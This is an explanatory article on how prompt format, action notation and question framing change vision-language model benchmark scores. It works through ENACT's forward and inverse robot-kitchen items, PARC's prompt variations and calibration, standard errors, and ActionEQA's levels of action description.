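# How prompt format changes the benchmark results of vision-language models

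## What a vision-language benchmark score consists of

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts, answer questions about documents and help control robots. To compare these models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers, and score each model's answers. The score depends on both the model's abilities and the prompt format, which includes the wording of the questions, the order of the answer options, the notation for actions and the form in which the model has to reply. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or score change when only the format changes.

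Modern VLMs usually combine a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). In a common design, the encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The joining part converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words and pieces of words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one long sequence and produces its answer piece by piece. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, took this design to an extreme by training only a joining part of 50 million parameters between a ready-made encoder and GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 processed the picture vectors exactly as if they were words. In such a design, a colon, a label and a patch of the picture all enter the same sequence,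 with no separate channel for layout, so any of them can affect the answer.

Each item in a vision-language benchmark is a question with its images and correct answer. The evaluator inserts the question and images into a prompt template (a fixed text with gaps), sends the result to the model, finds the answer in the reply and marks it right or wrong. Task accuracy is the share of items that the model answers entirely correctly. *Best Practice* (2026) says that the evaluation protocol covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the models and how to score their outputs. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

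### One item, taken apart

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. It has 8,972 items built from recordings of a simulated robot doing household work. Each item contains three to ten pictures from the robot's own camera, and the model has to order either the pictures or the actions between them. The table breaks down the version in which the model orders the pictures.

| Part | What the item contains | What the authors could choose freely |
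|---|---|---|
| Images | The starting view and two to nine later views, each 512 × 512 pixels | Size and labels |
| Question | Put the later views in the order in which they occurred | Whether to ask for pictures or actions, and whether to ask for an order at all |
| Action text | An ordered list of changes, such as "The fridge becomes open" | The notation, though not the events |
| Options | The later views, shuffled and numbered | The numbering and the shuffle |
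| Instructions | A role for the model, a procedure in six steps and an example answer | Everything |
| Required answer form | A Python list of whole numbers such as [1, 3, 2], with no reasoning or other text | Everything |
| Answer extraction and scoring | A program that reads the list, and a verifier that accepts any order consistent with the actions | How strictly to read the reply and what earns credit |

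The right-hand column is long, and some of what falls under it looks accidental and has little to do with knowing what happens when a robot opens a fridge. The later pictures are labeled "Future State Images" in the template's instructions but "Next State" in its example. The companion template for ordering actions has a rule against code formatting in the reply, but this one has no such rule. The action sentences switch between "becomes", "changes to be" and "transitions to be" for the same kind of event.

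Wang and colleagues used the same template for every model on each question type, reasoning that models should adapt to what users write. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science argues instead that, when the aim is to measure capability, testing a model with a poorly suited prompt shows little about what it could do with a better one. Both positions are reasonable, and they can lead to different scores for the same model on the same items.

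### The same kitchen, asked forward and backward

Suppose a robot opens a fridge and then moves a bowl from the countertop into the sink. Its camera takes one picture before the robot starts, one after it opens the fridge, and one after it moves the bowl.

Forward world modeling means identifying the states that follow from a starting state and some actions. The model receives the first picture and the two actions in their true order: the fridge opens, then the bowl moves into the sink. It also receives the two later pictures in shuffled order. Picture 1 shows the bowl in the sink and picture 2 shows it still on the countertop, so the correct answer is [2, 1].

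In inverse world modeling, the model sees a sequence of states and identifies the actions that produced it. Here the three pictures are in their true order and the two sentences are out of order, with the bowl as action 1 and the fridge as action 2. The correct answer is again [2, 1].

ENACT's formal version follows the same pattern. The pictures are o₀, o₁, …, o_(L−1), and the action a_k leads from o_k to the next picture. In the forward item, the model receives o₀, the actions in order and a shuffled set of the later pictures, and must give the permutation that restores o₁, …, o_(L−1). In the inverse item, it receives all the pictures in order and a shuffled set of actions, and must give the permutation that restores a₀, …, a_(L−2). Both items have L−1 things to arrange, but the forward item has the model compare candidate pictures with one another, while the inverse item has it match sentences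 to changes it can see. Because a single misplaced picture makes the whole answer wrong, ordering benchmarks often add pairwise accuracy, the share of individual steps that are correct.

Of the free choices, the action description and the world-model framing deserve the closest look. The action description is the notation in which the model receives an action. Opening the fridge can be written as an English sentence, as a symbolic predicate such as Open(fridge), or, in other benchmarks, as a row of numbers for the robot's movement. The world-model framing is the way a question about the effects of actions is posed. The model may have to predict the outcome, infer the action, choose among candidates, restore an order or compare two sequences. A new notation seems to leave the problem unchanged as long as the model can decode it, but a new framing may well turn it into a different problem,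 even when the kitchen, the robot and the bowl stay the same.

### Chance level

Chance level is the average score from blind guessing. With k options and one right answer, it is 1/k. For an ordering task, it is one divided by the number of possible orders, so chance level on an ENACT item is about 1/2 with three pictures, 1/6 with four, and 1 in 363,000 with ten. (The values are slightly higher wherever the verifier accepts more than one order.) Chance level therefore depends partly on the format. Rewriting the four-picture item as a choice among four candidate orders raises it from about 17% to 25% without any model improving.

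A score well below chance is also informative, because ignorance alone does not produce one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved 22.7% of ENACT's three-picture forward items, where guessing would have solved about half. Replies in an unusable form or a systematic error could explain the shortfall.

However, chance is not always the right baseline, because a model can sometimes beat it without seeing the images. Lee and colleagues ran their extended GLM-5.2 with and without the images on MMMU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Chance was 26.4%. The model scored 71.4% with the images and 63.6% without them, so most of its lead over guessing came from the text alone. On the multi-image tasks in BLINK, a test of visual perception, chance was 37.1%, and the model scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without them.

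That last figure also shows how answer extraction affects a score. When the model received several images, the official parsing program could find no answer in 44.5% of its replies, compared with 1.7% without images. The scoring procedure replaced each missing answer with a random choice. If those choices were right at the chance rate, they contributed between 16 and 17 of the 39.6 points, and the replies with a readable answer were right about 42% of the time. Counting every unreadable reply as wrong would have lowered the score to roughly 23%.

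### Standard error

Even with the format fixed, an accuracy is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its authors might have written. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with accuracy p on n items, it is

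√(p(1 − p)/n).

Each figure in ENACT's comparison of action descriptions is based on about 145 items. If a model scores 50% on 145 items, the standard error is √(0.25/145), or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 42% to 58%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. At 10% accuracy with 145 items, it is about 2.5 points.

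The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is not quite true of ENACT. Its items come from one recording for each of 29 household activities, so many share a kitchen, a set of objects and sometimes the same pictures. Miller gives a correction for grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one (1.34 points against 0.44). The 4.2 points in the example are therefore probably too low for a benchmark built like ENACT.

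The appropriate standard error depends on which accuracy is being estimated. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Many evaluators do not consider this distinction. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) describes the dominant practice as reporting a single accuracy per model without testing the gap between models. In one published table of nine language models tested on 14,042 questions, he found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking could have been sampling noise.

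These standard errors don't include variation from the prompt format, because they are calculated for a single fixed template. With 100,000 items, the standard error at a score of 50% falls to 0.16 points, but a different template could still change the score by five points.

### Format sensitivity in text-only models

Researchers first measured that movement in models that take only text. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that varies a prompt's separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering without changing its content. For example, a format might put "Passage" or "PASSAGE" before a text, followed by a colon or a line break. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The gap reached 76 percentage points on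 Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, but the median gap with ten random formats per task was 7.5 points. Neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often separated by less than that, and ten formats give only a lower bound on the full range. The gaps persisted in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included more worked examples. The formats that suited one model also did not always suit another, so a comparison in one fixed format can favour one model by accident.

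*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to several changes at once. For 7,800 multiple-choice questions, it varied the symbols that number the options, the separators between them, their order, the wording of the instruction and the presence of worked examples. This gives more than 6,500 versions of each question, and the collection holds over 250 million altered prompts with the models' outputs. The accuracy of OLMo, an open research model, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Part of that range may arise because one of the orders always puts the correct option first, so a model that favours a position will do extremely well or extremely badly. Averaged over all the other variations, the choice of wording alone changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8%. The size of these swings is a poor guide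 to the models of late 2026, because the tests used older models. Habba and colleagues tested open models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier. None of the tests involved a picture, but later studies, including *Promptception*, extended the question to VLMs.

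## Deciding which prompt changes leave the task the same

An evaluator has to decide whether two prompt formats set the same task before treating a score gap between them as prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model scores 60% in one format and 50% in the other. If the task is the same, the ten-point gap is due to presentation. If the second format leaves out a clue or requires another ability, the gap may only mean that the second task is harder.

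### Four kinds of change

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows a model an alpaca on the left and an otter on the right and asks "Which animal has longer fur?", with the options "(A) Left" and "(B) Right". An evaluator could change this item in four ways.

A surface change affects only punctuation, spacing or labels. For example, the options might become "1. Left" and "2. Right". The formats that Sclar and colleagues generated for text-only models differed in this way.

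A rewording changes the sentence but keeps the correct answer, as in "State which animal has longer fur." In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a language model reworded almost 54,000 benchmark questions. The answer options kept their original order, so only the wording varied. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) gave early evidence that simple rewordings lead to inconsistent outputs from VLMs.

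Other changes give the model more or less information or guidance. A hint about alpaca wool would do this, and so would a worked procedure like the six steps in ENACT's template, or a role like the careless student in *Promptception* (2025), a study of ten VLMs. A question can also include a clue by accident. One question in MMBench, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures, mentioned that a dog was jumping and playing Frisbee, so a model could rule out two of the four options without seeing the picture. Schmalfuss and colleagues shortened the question to ask what the dog does. Any drop in accuracy after that edit would measure how much the clue had helped.

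Finally, a change can alter the correct answer or the ability that the item requires. Changing the question to "Which animal has shorter fur?" makes the otter the correct answer. Asking for the length of the fur in centimeters would keep the subject but require an estimate instead of a comparison.

### PARC's eleven variations

In PARC (Prompt Analysis via Reliability and Calibration), Schmalfuss and colleagues divide prompt variations into reformulations, which keep the correct answer, and semantic changes, which alter it. They apply both kinds to the question and to the picture. LLaMA3-70B, a language model from Meta, wrote the new questions, and the researchers checked the semantic changes by hand. In one example, which compares the fur of an alpaca and an otter, they changed the image by replacing the alpaca with an animal whose fur was shorter than the otter's.

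The study covered 22 open models from seven families (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL, CogVLM, CogVLM2, InternVL2 and Cambrian) and seven datasets. Six of the datasets (MIT-States, MIT-Attributes, VAW-States, VAW-Attributes, NYU-Depth V2 and Fashionpedia) ask for a comparison of two pictures. The seventh, MMBench, has only one picture per question, so there is no second picture to swap with the first.

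The table gives averages over models and datasets. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. Consistency measures whether the answer stayed the same after a reformulation, or changed after a semantic change, regardless of whether the answer was right.

| Variation | Example | New correct answer? | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Which animal has longer fur? | | 0.49 | |
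| Instruction | State which animal has longer fur. | No | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Concise | Which fur is longer? | No | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Verbose | In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? | No | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blur | Blurred picture | No | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Lighting | Brighter picture | No | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Rotation | Picture turned by 90° | No | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Negation | Which animal has not longer fur? | Yes | 0.39 | 0.35 |
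| More to less | Which animal has less long fur? | Yes | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Antonym | Which animal has shorter fur? | Yes | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Image swap | Otter left, alpaca right | Yes | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Image exchange | A short-haired animal replaces the alpaca | Yes | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that prompt changes that alter the expected answer do more damage than rewording. The consistency column clearly supports this, since every reformulation scores above every semantic change. However, a model that always answers "Left" without understanding the question gets a perfect consistency score under reformulation and the worst possible score when the correct answer is swapped. Some of the gap may therefore come from fixed answering habits.

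The accuracy results are less consistent. Swapping the images changes every correct answer, yet accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.53 on the six datasets that allow it. On those six, accuracy was higher with negation (0.43) than with the verbose wording (0.40) or the brighter picture (0.37). Negation looks worse in the overall average because of MMBench, where accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.14. Antonyms and exchanged images lowered accuracy severely on most datasets, so the general conclusion still holds, with exceptions.

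InternVL2-40B was the most robust of the 22 models. Larger models did better within a family, but the family mattered more than size, and Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that well-curated training data explains the difference. All the models are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

### What the calibration is for

Some of these changes also affect how often a guess is right. If a picture shows a red pen and the options are pen, notebook and cup, "Which object is red?" has one correct option and "Which object is not red?" has two. Guessing would therefore score 33% on questions of the first type and 67% on their negations. A model that scores 60% on the first type and 75% on the negations beats guessing by more on the first type, despite the lower score.

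PARC's calibration rescales a score s by the score s_rand that guessing would achieve:

s_calib = (s − s_rand) / (1 − s_rand) when s is at or above s_rand,

s_calib = (s − s_rand) / s_rand when s is below it.

In the pen example, calibration turns 60% into 0.40 and 75% into 0.25, so the order reverses. The order also reversed on MMBench, where guessing gets 27% on the original questions. Several models had higher raw accuracy on the negated questions than on the originals, but lower calibrated accuracy. On NYU-Depth V2, which has two options and therefore a 50% chance level for both versions, models did worse on the negated questions even before calibration. This makes the calibrated order on MMBench more believable.

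The reliability score combines accuracy with certainty. From the probabilities that a model gives to the options, a method called conformal prediction builds a set of likely answers that contains the correct one at least 90% of the time. With |P| options, of which |C| are likely, certainty is

cert = 1 − (|C| − 1) / (|P| − 1).

Certainty (cert) equals 1 when only one option is likely and 0 when the method cannot rule out any option. For datasets with a chance level of 50%, reliability is (2 · acc − 1) · cert, where acc is accuracy, so a model with 80% accuracy and a certainty of 0.5 scores 0.3. A confidently wrong model scores near −1. For other chance levels, acc is replaced by acc^m, with m = log 2 / log(1/acc_rand), where acc_rand is the chance level, so that random guessing still scores 0.

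Schmalfuss and colleagues say that a reliability of 0.3 guarantees a certainty and a calibrated accuracy of at least 0.3. The guarantee for calibrated accuracy holds at a chance level of 50% but can fail below it. On MMBench, a fully certain model with 60% accuracy would have a reliability of 0.53 but a calibrated accuracy of only 0.45. Calculating reliability also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

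Calibration corrects only for guessing. A negated question still requires the model to handle the word "not", so it remains a different task from the original, even though calibration makes the baseline fairer.

### Five tests of sameness

The easiest test is whether both formats have the same correct answer. An evaluator should work out the answer again for each altered item, because a rule that holds for most items can fail on some. For example, rotating a picture by 90° doesn't change whose fur is longer, but it does change the answer to "which direction is the teddy bear facing?", an example question in PARC's rewriting instructions.

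Both versions of a prompt should also contain the same information. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the other. For text, a practical test is to convert the prompt into the new format and back, then check what is missing. PARC's instructions for making questions concise fail this test, because one of their example answers shortens "Which cloud is whiter?" to "Which cloud?" Blurring a picture also loses information, even though PARC counts it as a reformulation.

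The evaluator should next check whether both prompts have the same chance level. If they don't, calibration makes the scores easier to compare, but the evaluator should also ask why the levels differ. If the reason is an extra correct option, the question has usually changed.

The scoring rule also has to stay the same. PARC scores negated MMBench questions differently from the originals, accepting any reply that contains at least one correct option but not the originally correct one. Scoring can affect results more than any change of wording. One CogVLM model had an average calibrated accuracy of −0.15 when scored on its written replies and 0.35 when scored on its most probable option.

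The most demanding test is whether people score equally under both formats. Separate groups should answer each version, so that nobody remembers an item from the other one. With 500 answers per format, about 90% of them correct, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±3.7 percentage points, so small studies can miss a real gap. Easy items can also hide a gap, because people can score near 100% under both formats even when one is harder. Recording the time per item helps detect such differences.

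Evaluators rarely run this last test when they study prompt formats. Schmalfuss and colleagues did not test people on their variations. Wang and colleagues tested people on ENACT's forward and inverse items, but not on the symbolic and emoji actions they tried on one model. Research on analogies in text-only models is an exception. *Response* (2023) describes giving people and GPT-3 letter puzzles in a made-up alphabet, and treats the human results as a check that the new puzzles were valid.

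A common substitute is to ask people whether the two versions mean the same thing. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with an automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports about 1,250 pairs, with identical counts for the three benchmarks that the papers share, so both papers probably describe the same annotation work. The result was less reassuring in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where three annotators rated whether pairs of prompts required the same task and gave an average of 76 out of 100, although an automatic measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.93 out of 1. Such judgments can catch a change of meaning, but they don't reliably show whether one version is harder than the other.

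### Is an action in symbols the same task?

Open(fridge) and "The fridge becomes open" describe the same event. If an evaluator replaces one with the other throughout an ENACT item, the correct answer, chance level and scoring rule stay the same. The information also stays the same, as long as the symbols cover every change in the sentence. By this reasoning, a model that understands what happens in the kitchen should handle either notation.

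Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SEAM* that a capable reasoner could and perhaps should perform consistently whether a problem is given in written notation or as an image, if necessary by translating one into the other. They gave 21 VLMs the same chess, chemistry, music and graph theory problems in both forms. GPT-5 scored 80% with the notation and 63% with the image.

The case against treating the task as the same uses Larkin and Simon's other concept, computational equivalence, which also requires that a reader can draw the same inferences from both versions about as easily and quickly. In their example, someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters knows both alphabets but will struggle to read Russian in Roman letters. Similarly, a model might be able to predict what follows from opening a fridge but make mistakes when it also has to decode symbols.

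Decoding is hard to isolate, though. Tang and colleagues found that several models split chemical and chess notation into meaningless pieces before processing it. When they made Qwen2.5-VL-72B read chess positions one symbol at a time, its accuracy barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that splitting the notation this way helped but that the model had little training with it, so the cause is still unclear.

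People can't judge on their own whether a prompt change leaves the task the same, because a notation that is awkward for a person may suit a model. Most people would presumably prefer a drawing of a graph to a grid of zeros and ones, but Claude Opus 4.1 solved 97% of the graph problems when given the grid and 39% when given the drawing.

Educational testing has a useful concept for such cases, the accommodation. An editorial, *Some Thoughts and Considerations on Accommodations in Testing*, cites a definition of this as a change that makes a test accessible but "does not alter the construct being measured". The construct is the ability the test is meant to measure. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities Slides* (2025), from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives the example of a student with a severe visual impairment who has a history exam read aloud.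 The exam still measures knowledge of history, but a reading test given this way would no longer measure the student's reading.

By that standard, symbols pose the same task when the score is meant to cover work with symbolic input, as it might for a robot's planning software. When the score is meant to measure only knowledge of actions and their effects, decoding the symbols is an extra demand, and the evaluator should test it separately. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this kind for puzzles in rearranged alphabets. Before interpreting errors on the puzzles, the researchers asked GPT models which letter came before or after another in the new alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. A similar test for ENACT could ask the model to translate each predicate into English. If the model failed, the notation would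 be a likely source of its errors. The notation could still be a problem if the model succeeded, since a model may decode one predicate at a time and still struggle to decode nine while ordering pictures.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) disputes the conclusions critics drew from such puzzles and presents evidence that language models can solve the altered versions. The argument has continued partly because a wrong answer in an unfamiliar alphabet could come from a failure of reasoning or from difficulty with the alphabet itself.

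### Are forward and inverse questions one task or two?

There is a case for treating the forward and inverse questions as one task. Both come from the same recording and, once solved, produce the same storyline, with every action between the right pictures. Human accuracy was also similar. Averaged over all lengths, people solved 87.9% of the forward items and 89.2% of the inverse ones. GPT-5, however, did about ten points better on the inverse items.

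But equal human scores don't show that people used the same ability. Wang and colleagues propose that forward items require reasoning from an action to its effect, that inverse items require inferring a cause, and that both share several other abilities. The items also require different amounts of searching. With ten pictures, the inverse item involves nine neighboring pairs, while the forward item can take up to 45 comparisons, because the solver has nine candidates for the first place, eight for the second, and so on. The human interface may have hidden some of this difference, since annotators filled slots on a screen instead of writing a list, and the inverse screen set out each pair of neighboring pictures.

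The scoring rules also differ. A forward answer must include every visible change at each step, while an inverse answer may leave some out as long as it adds none. This difference probably matters little, since only about 1.5% to 2.3% of the accepted answers that Wang and colleagues examined omitted part of a change.

Forward and inverse questions are therefore better treated as two related tasks, because they start from different information and require different searches. Averaging their scores hides a difference in ability. A gap between the two directions is evidence about world modeling, while prompt sensitivity is how much the results within one direction change when the wording or notation varies.

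## Changing how actions are described

To measure how the notation for actions affects a score, an evaluator has to rewrite the actions while keeping the pictures, questions and correct answers fixed. ENACT reports a test of this kind on one model. Two studies from 2026 cover more models, but they change other things along with the notation, so the causes of the differences they found are harder to identify.

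### The same actions as sentences, predicates and emoji

Models do better on ENACT's inverse items than on its forward ones, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether language was the reason. A model trained on many sentences about opening fridges may match such sentences to pictures more easily because the wording is familiar. If that were the whole explanation, describing the actions in an unfamiliar notation should eliminate the advantage.

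InternVL3.5-241B, an open model from Shanghai AI Lab, was tested on 2,304 items with the actions written in three ways: ENACT's usual English sentences, symbolic predicates and emoji-style codes. The pictures and questions stayed the same.

ENACT stores each action as a set of changes to a scene graph, which lists the objects in a scene with their states and relations. When the robot lifts a bowl out of the sink, the graph gains the relation RightGrasping between the robot and the bowl and loses Inside between the bowl and the sink. The loss can be written as a sentence, "The bowl stopped being inside the drop-in sink," or as a predicate change, the removal of Inside(bowl, sink). A hypothetical emoji code could express it with a bowl, a crossed-out arrow and a tap.

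The notations are more alike than their names suggest. Some of ENACT's sentences are hardly natural English, such as "The robot r1 becomes using the right gripper to grasp the head cabbage." The predicates are mostly English words, so a model trained on English can infer what Inside and RightGrasping mean.

The table gives task accuracy in percent. The gap is inverse accuracy minus forward accuracy, in percentage points. The number of steps is the number of pictures in an item. The last row pools all the lengths after converting the percentages back into item counts. Each length has 145 items in each direction, except ten steps, which has 137.

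| Steps | Forward, sentences | Forward, predicates | Forward, emoji | Inverse, sentences | Inverse, predicates | Inverse, emoji | Gap, sentences | Gap, predicates | Gap, emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.97 | 67.59 | 65.52 | 83.45 | 79.86 | 77.24 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 35.17 | 40.00 | 44.14 | 60.69 | 51.03 | 48.28 | 25.5 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 27.59 | 20.00 | 18.62 | 44.14 | 40.00 | 35.17 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 |
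| 6 | 8.97 | 9.66 | 11.03 | 24.83 | 23.45 | 23.45 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| 7 | 6.90 | 4.14 | 8.28 | 13.79 | 8.97 | 12.41 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 2.07 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 7.59 | 5.52 | 7.59 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 4.14 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| All | 18.9 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

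At three steps, accuracy in both directions drops a little with each move away from English. The largest drop is on the inverse items, from 83.45% with sentences to 77.24% with emoji. This difference is nine items out of 145, or 6.2 points with a standard error of 4.7, so chance could easily explain it.

### The shrinking gap at four steps

Notation appears to matter far more in the four-step results. As it changes from sentences to predicates to emoji, forward accuracy rises from 35.17% to 40.00% and 44.14%, while inverse accuracy falls from 60.69% to 51.03% and 48.28%. The inverse lead shrinks from 25.5 points to 11.0 and then 4.1. Someone who saw only this row might conclude that the lead came mostly from the English wording.

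To see how much of this noise could explain, start with the standard error of a gap between two independent accuracies. With sentences it is

√(0.3517 × 0.6483/145 + 0.6069 × 0.3931/145) ≈ 5.7 points.

With emoji, the standard error of the gap is about 5.9 points. The gap shrinks by 21.4 points between the two notations, and the standard error of that change is √(5.7² + 5.9²), or roughly 8.1 points, so the change is about 2.6 standard errors. If the notation had no effect, a change at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.9% of the time.

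The four-step row stands out because it is the most extreme of eight, so its change is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had singled out those items in advance. If the eight lengths were independent, the chance that at least one would show such a change would be 1 − 0.991⁸, or about 7%. The shrinkage from sentences to predicates is even weaker evidence, at 14.5 points, or 1.8 standard errors.

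The five-step items give another reason for doubt, because their gap doesn't shrink. It is 16.6 points with sentences, 20.0 with predicates and 16.6 with emoji. When emoji replaced sentences, the model got 13 more forward items right at four steps and 13 fewer at five. It is hard to see why emoji would make a model better at arranging three pictures but worse at arranging four.

Pairwise accuracy is similarly unstable. At four steps, it is 12.0 points higher on inverse items than on forward items with sentences, 1.4 points higher with predicates, and 3.2 points lower with emoji. At five steps, the inverse lead grows from 4.3 points with sentences to 9.7 with predicates and 10.5 with emoji.

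The calculation treats the three notations as if each had its own set of items, but the items are the same, and one that is hard in sentences is probably hard in emoji too. This overlap usually makes the true standard error of a change smaller than calculated, and a paired test on the item-by-item answers would account for it. ENACT's items also share recordings, which makes the standard error larger. The published percentages aren't enough to determine which effect is stronger.

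### Random noise in the predicates

Another experiment helps to judge the four-step result. Wang and colleagues randomly perturbed the predicates in the lists of changes and reran InternVL3.5-241B on 2,304 items with three random seeds. This tests the effect of noisy information more than that of notation, because a perturbed predicate may no longer describe what happened.

Accuracy changed little, with every result, averaged over the seeds, within about 2.3 points of the result with the original sentences. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.4 points for three-step forward items and 0.7 for three-step inverse items. Four-step inverse items had the largest spread, 3.4 points, which is only about five items. The inverse advantage remained at every length where the model solved a reasonable number of items.

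However, Wang and colleagues don't say how much noise they used or whether it removed, added or replaced predicates. Mild noise would produce small differences in any model. An ordering task can also tolerate some errors, because the remaining predicates may be enough to identify each picture. The small spread is therefore evidence that ENACT's results are stable under this particular noise, but it doesn't show that the model can work with badly corrupted action text.

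The experiment is still a useful baseline for emoji. With noisy predicates, the four-step gap averaged 20.9 points and varied by a few points across seeds, so the emoji gap of 4.1 points is well outside this range. Emoji therefore probably changed the model's answers on these particular four-step items in a way that small disturbances of the text did not. It is much less certain whether the same would happen on newly written four-step items, and the 7% figure applies to that question.

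### How much of the inverse advantage comes from language?

Pooling all the lengths gives a clearer result and avoids having to pick one. Out of 1,152 forward items, the model solved 218 with sentences, 208 with predicates and 216 with emoji, so the notation made almost no difference. On the inverse items, it solved 346, 307 and 300. The drop from sentences to emoji is 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 if the results are independent, so it is probably real.

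Wang and colleagues conclude that their findings are "not driven solely by natural-language priors", meaning the habits and expectations a model learns from ordinary text. The pooled results support this. With emoji, the inverse advantage is still 7.3 points, about five standard errors above zero. Task accuracy is also higher on the inverse items at every length from three to nine steps, in all three notations.

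Familiar wording may still explain part of the advantage. The pooled gap shrinks from 11.1 points to 7.3 when emoji replace sentences, and the whole reduction comes from the inverse items, where the language explanation predicts it. Taken at face value, this means familiar wording accounts for about a third of the advantage. But the 3.8-point reduction has a standard error of about 2.0, so the data would fit any share from nothing to around 70%.

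The test may also underestimate the role of language, because the predicates contain English words and emoji appear throughout training text, usually with stable meanings. Invented words with a glossary would be less familiar to models, but the evaluator would then need a separate translation test, like the one suggested earlier for predicates.

The experiment tested only InternVL3.5-241B, so it can't show whether changing the notation would change how models rank. The order on four-step inverse items would stay the same if every model lost the same number of points, but it could change a great deal if only some lost points. On the full benchmark, with actions described in sentences, InternVL solved 59.8% of those items, GLM-4.5V 57.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 53.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.3%. If InternVL lost 12.4 points, as it did with emoji in the experiment, and the others lost nothing, it would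 fall from first to last among these four.

### From goals to motor commands

*ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ENACT, uses a much wider range of action descriptions. It tested 34 VLMs on 8,795 multiple-choice questions about real recordings of robot arms. In the forward questions, the model receives a picture and an action and chooses which of four pictures comes next. In the inverse questions, it receives the pictures from before and after the action and chooses among four actions.

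The questions describe actions at three levels. A high-level description gives the goal in ordinary language. A mid-level description gives the directions of movement in words, using 14 labels. A low-level description is a row of seven numbers: the movement along three axes in meters, the rotation around each axis in degrees, and the change in the gripper. The averages in the table cover forward and inverse questions from DROID and BridgeData V2, the two robot datasets with questions at all three levels. Random guessing would score 25%.

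| Level | Example | Mean of 34 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Put the lemon on the plate | 47.8% | 68.9% | 96.9% |
| Mid | Move along positive Y direction, Rotate clockwise around Z-axis | 28.9% | 43.4% | 95.0% |
| Low | [0.1084, 0.0466, −0.0387, 2.2419, −10.5585, −6.2736, 0.2281] | 37.6% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Surprisingly, the models did worst at the middle level, averaging 8.7 points less with plain words about movement than with a row of decimals. The standard error across the models was 1.2 points, so the difference is too large to be chance variation between them. The two people who answered the questions did about equally well at all three levels. Bao and colleagues conclude that VLMs struggle to connect verbal descriptions of motion, especially rotation, with three-dimensional space.

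These differences may not come from notation alone, because the levels also give the model different information. "Put the lemon on the plate" names the objects and the result, so a model can answer a forward question by looking for a lemon on a plate. The lower levels describe only how the robot's hand and gripper move, so by the tests in the previous section they pose a different task. The number of questions also varies by level.

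The mid and low levels are easier to compare because Bao and colleagues derived the verbal labels from the numbers. But they built the wrong options for inverse questions differently at each level. At the mid level, they chose other combinations of related labels. At the low level, they edited the correct row of numbers, for example by reversing signs, setting the largest movement to zero or putting values on the wrong axes.

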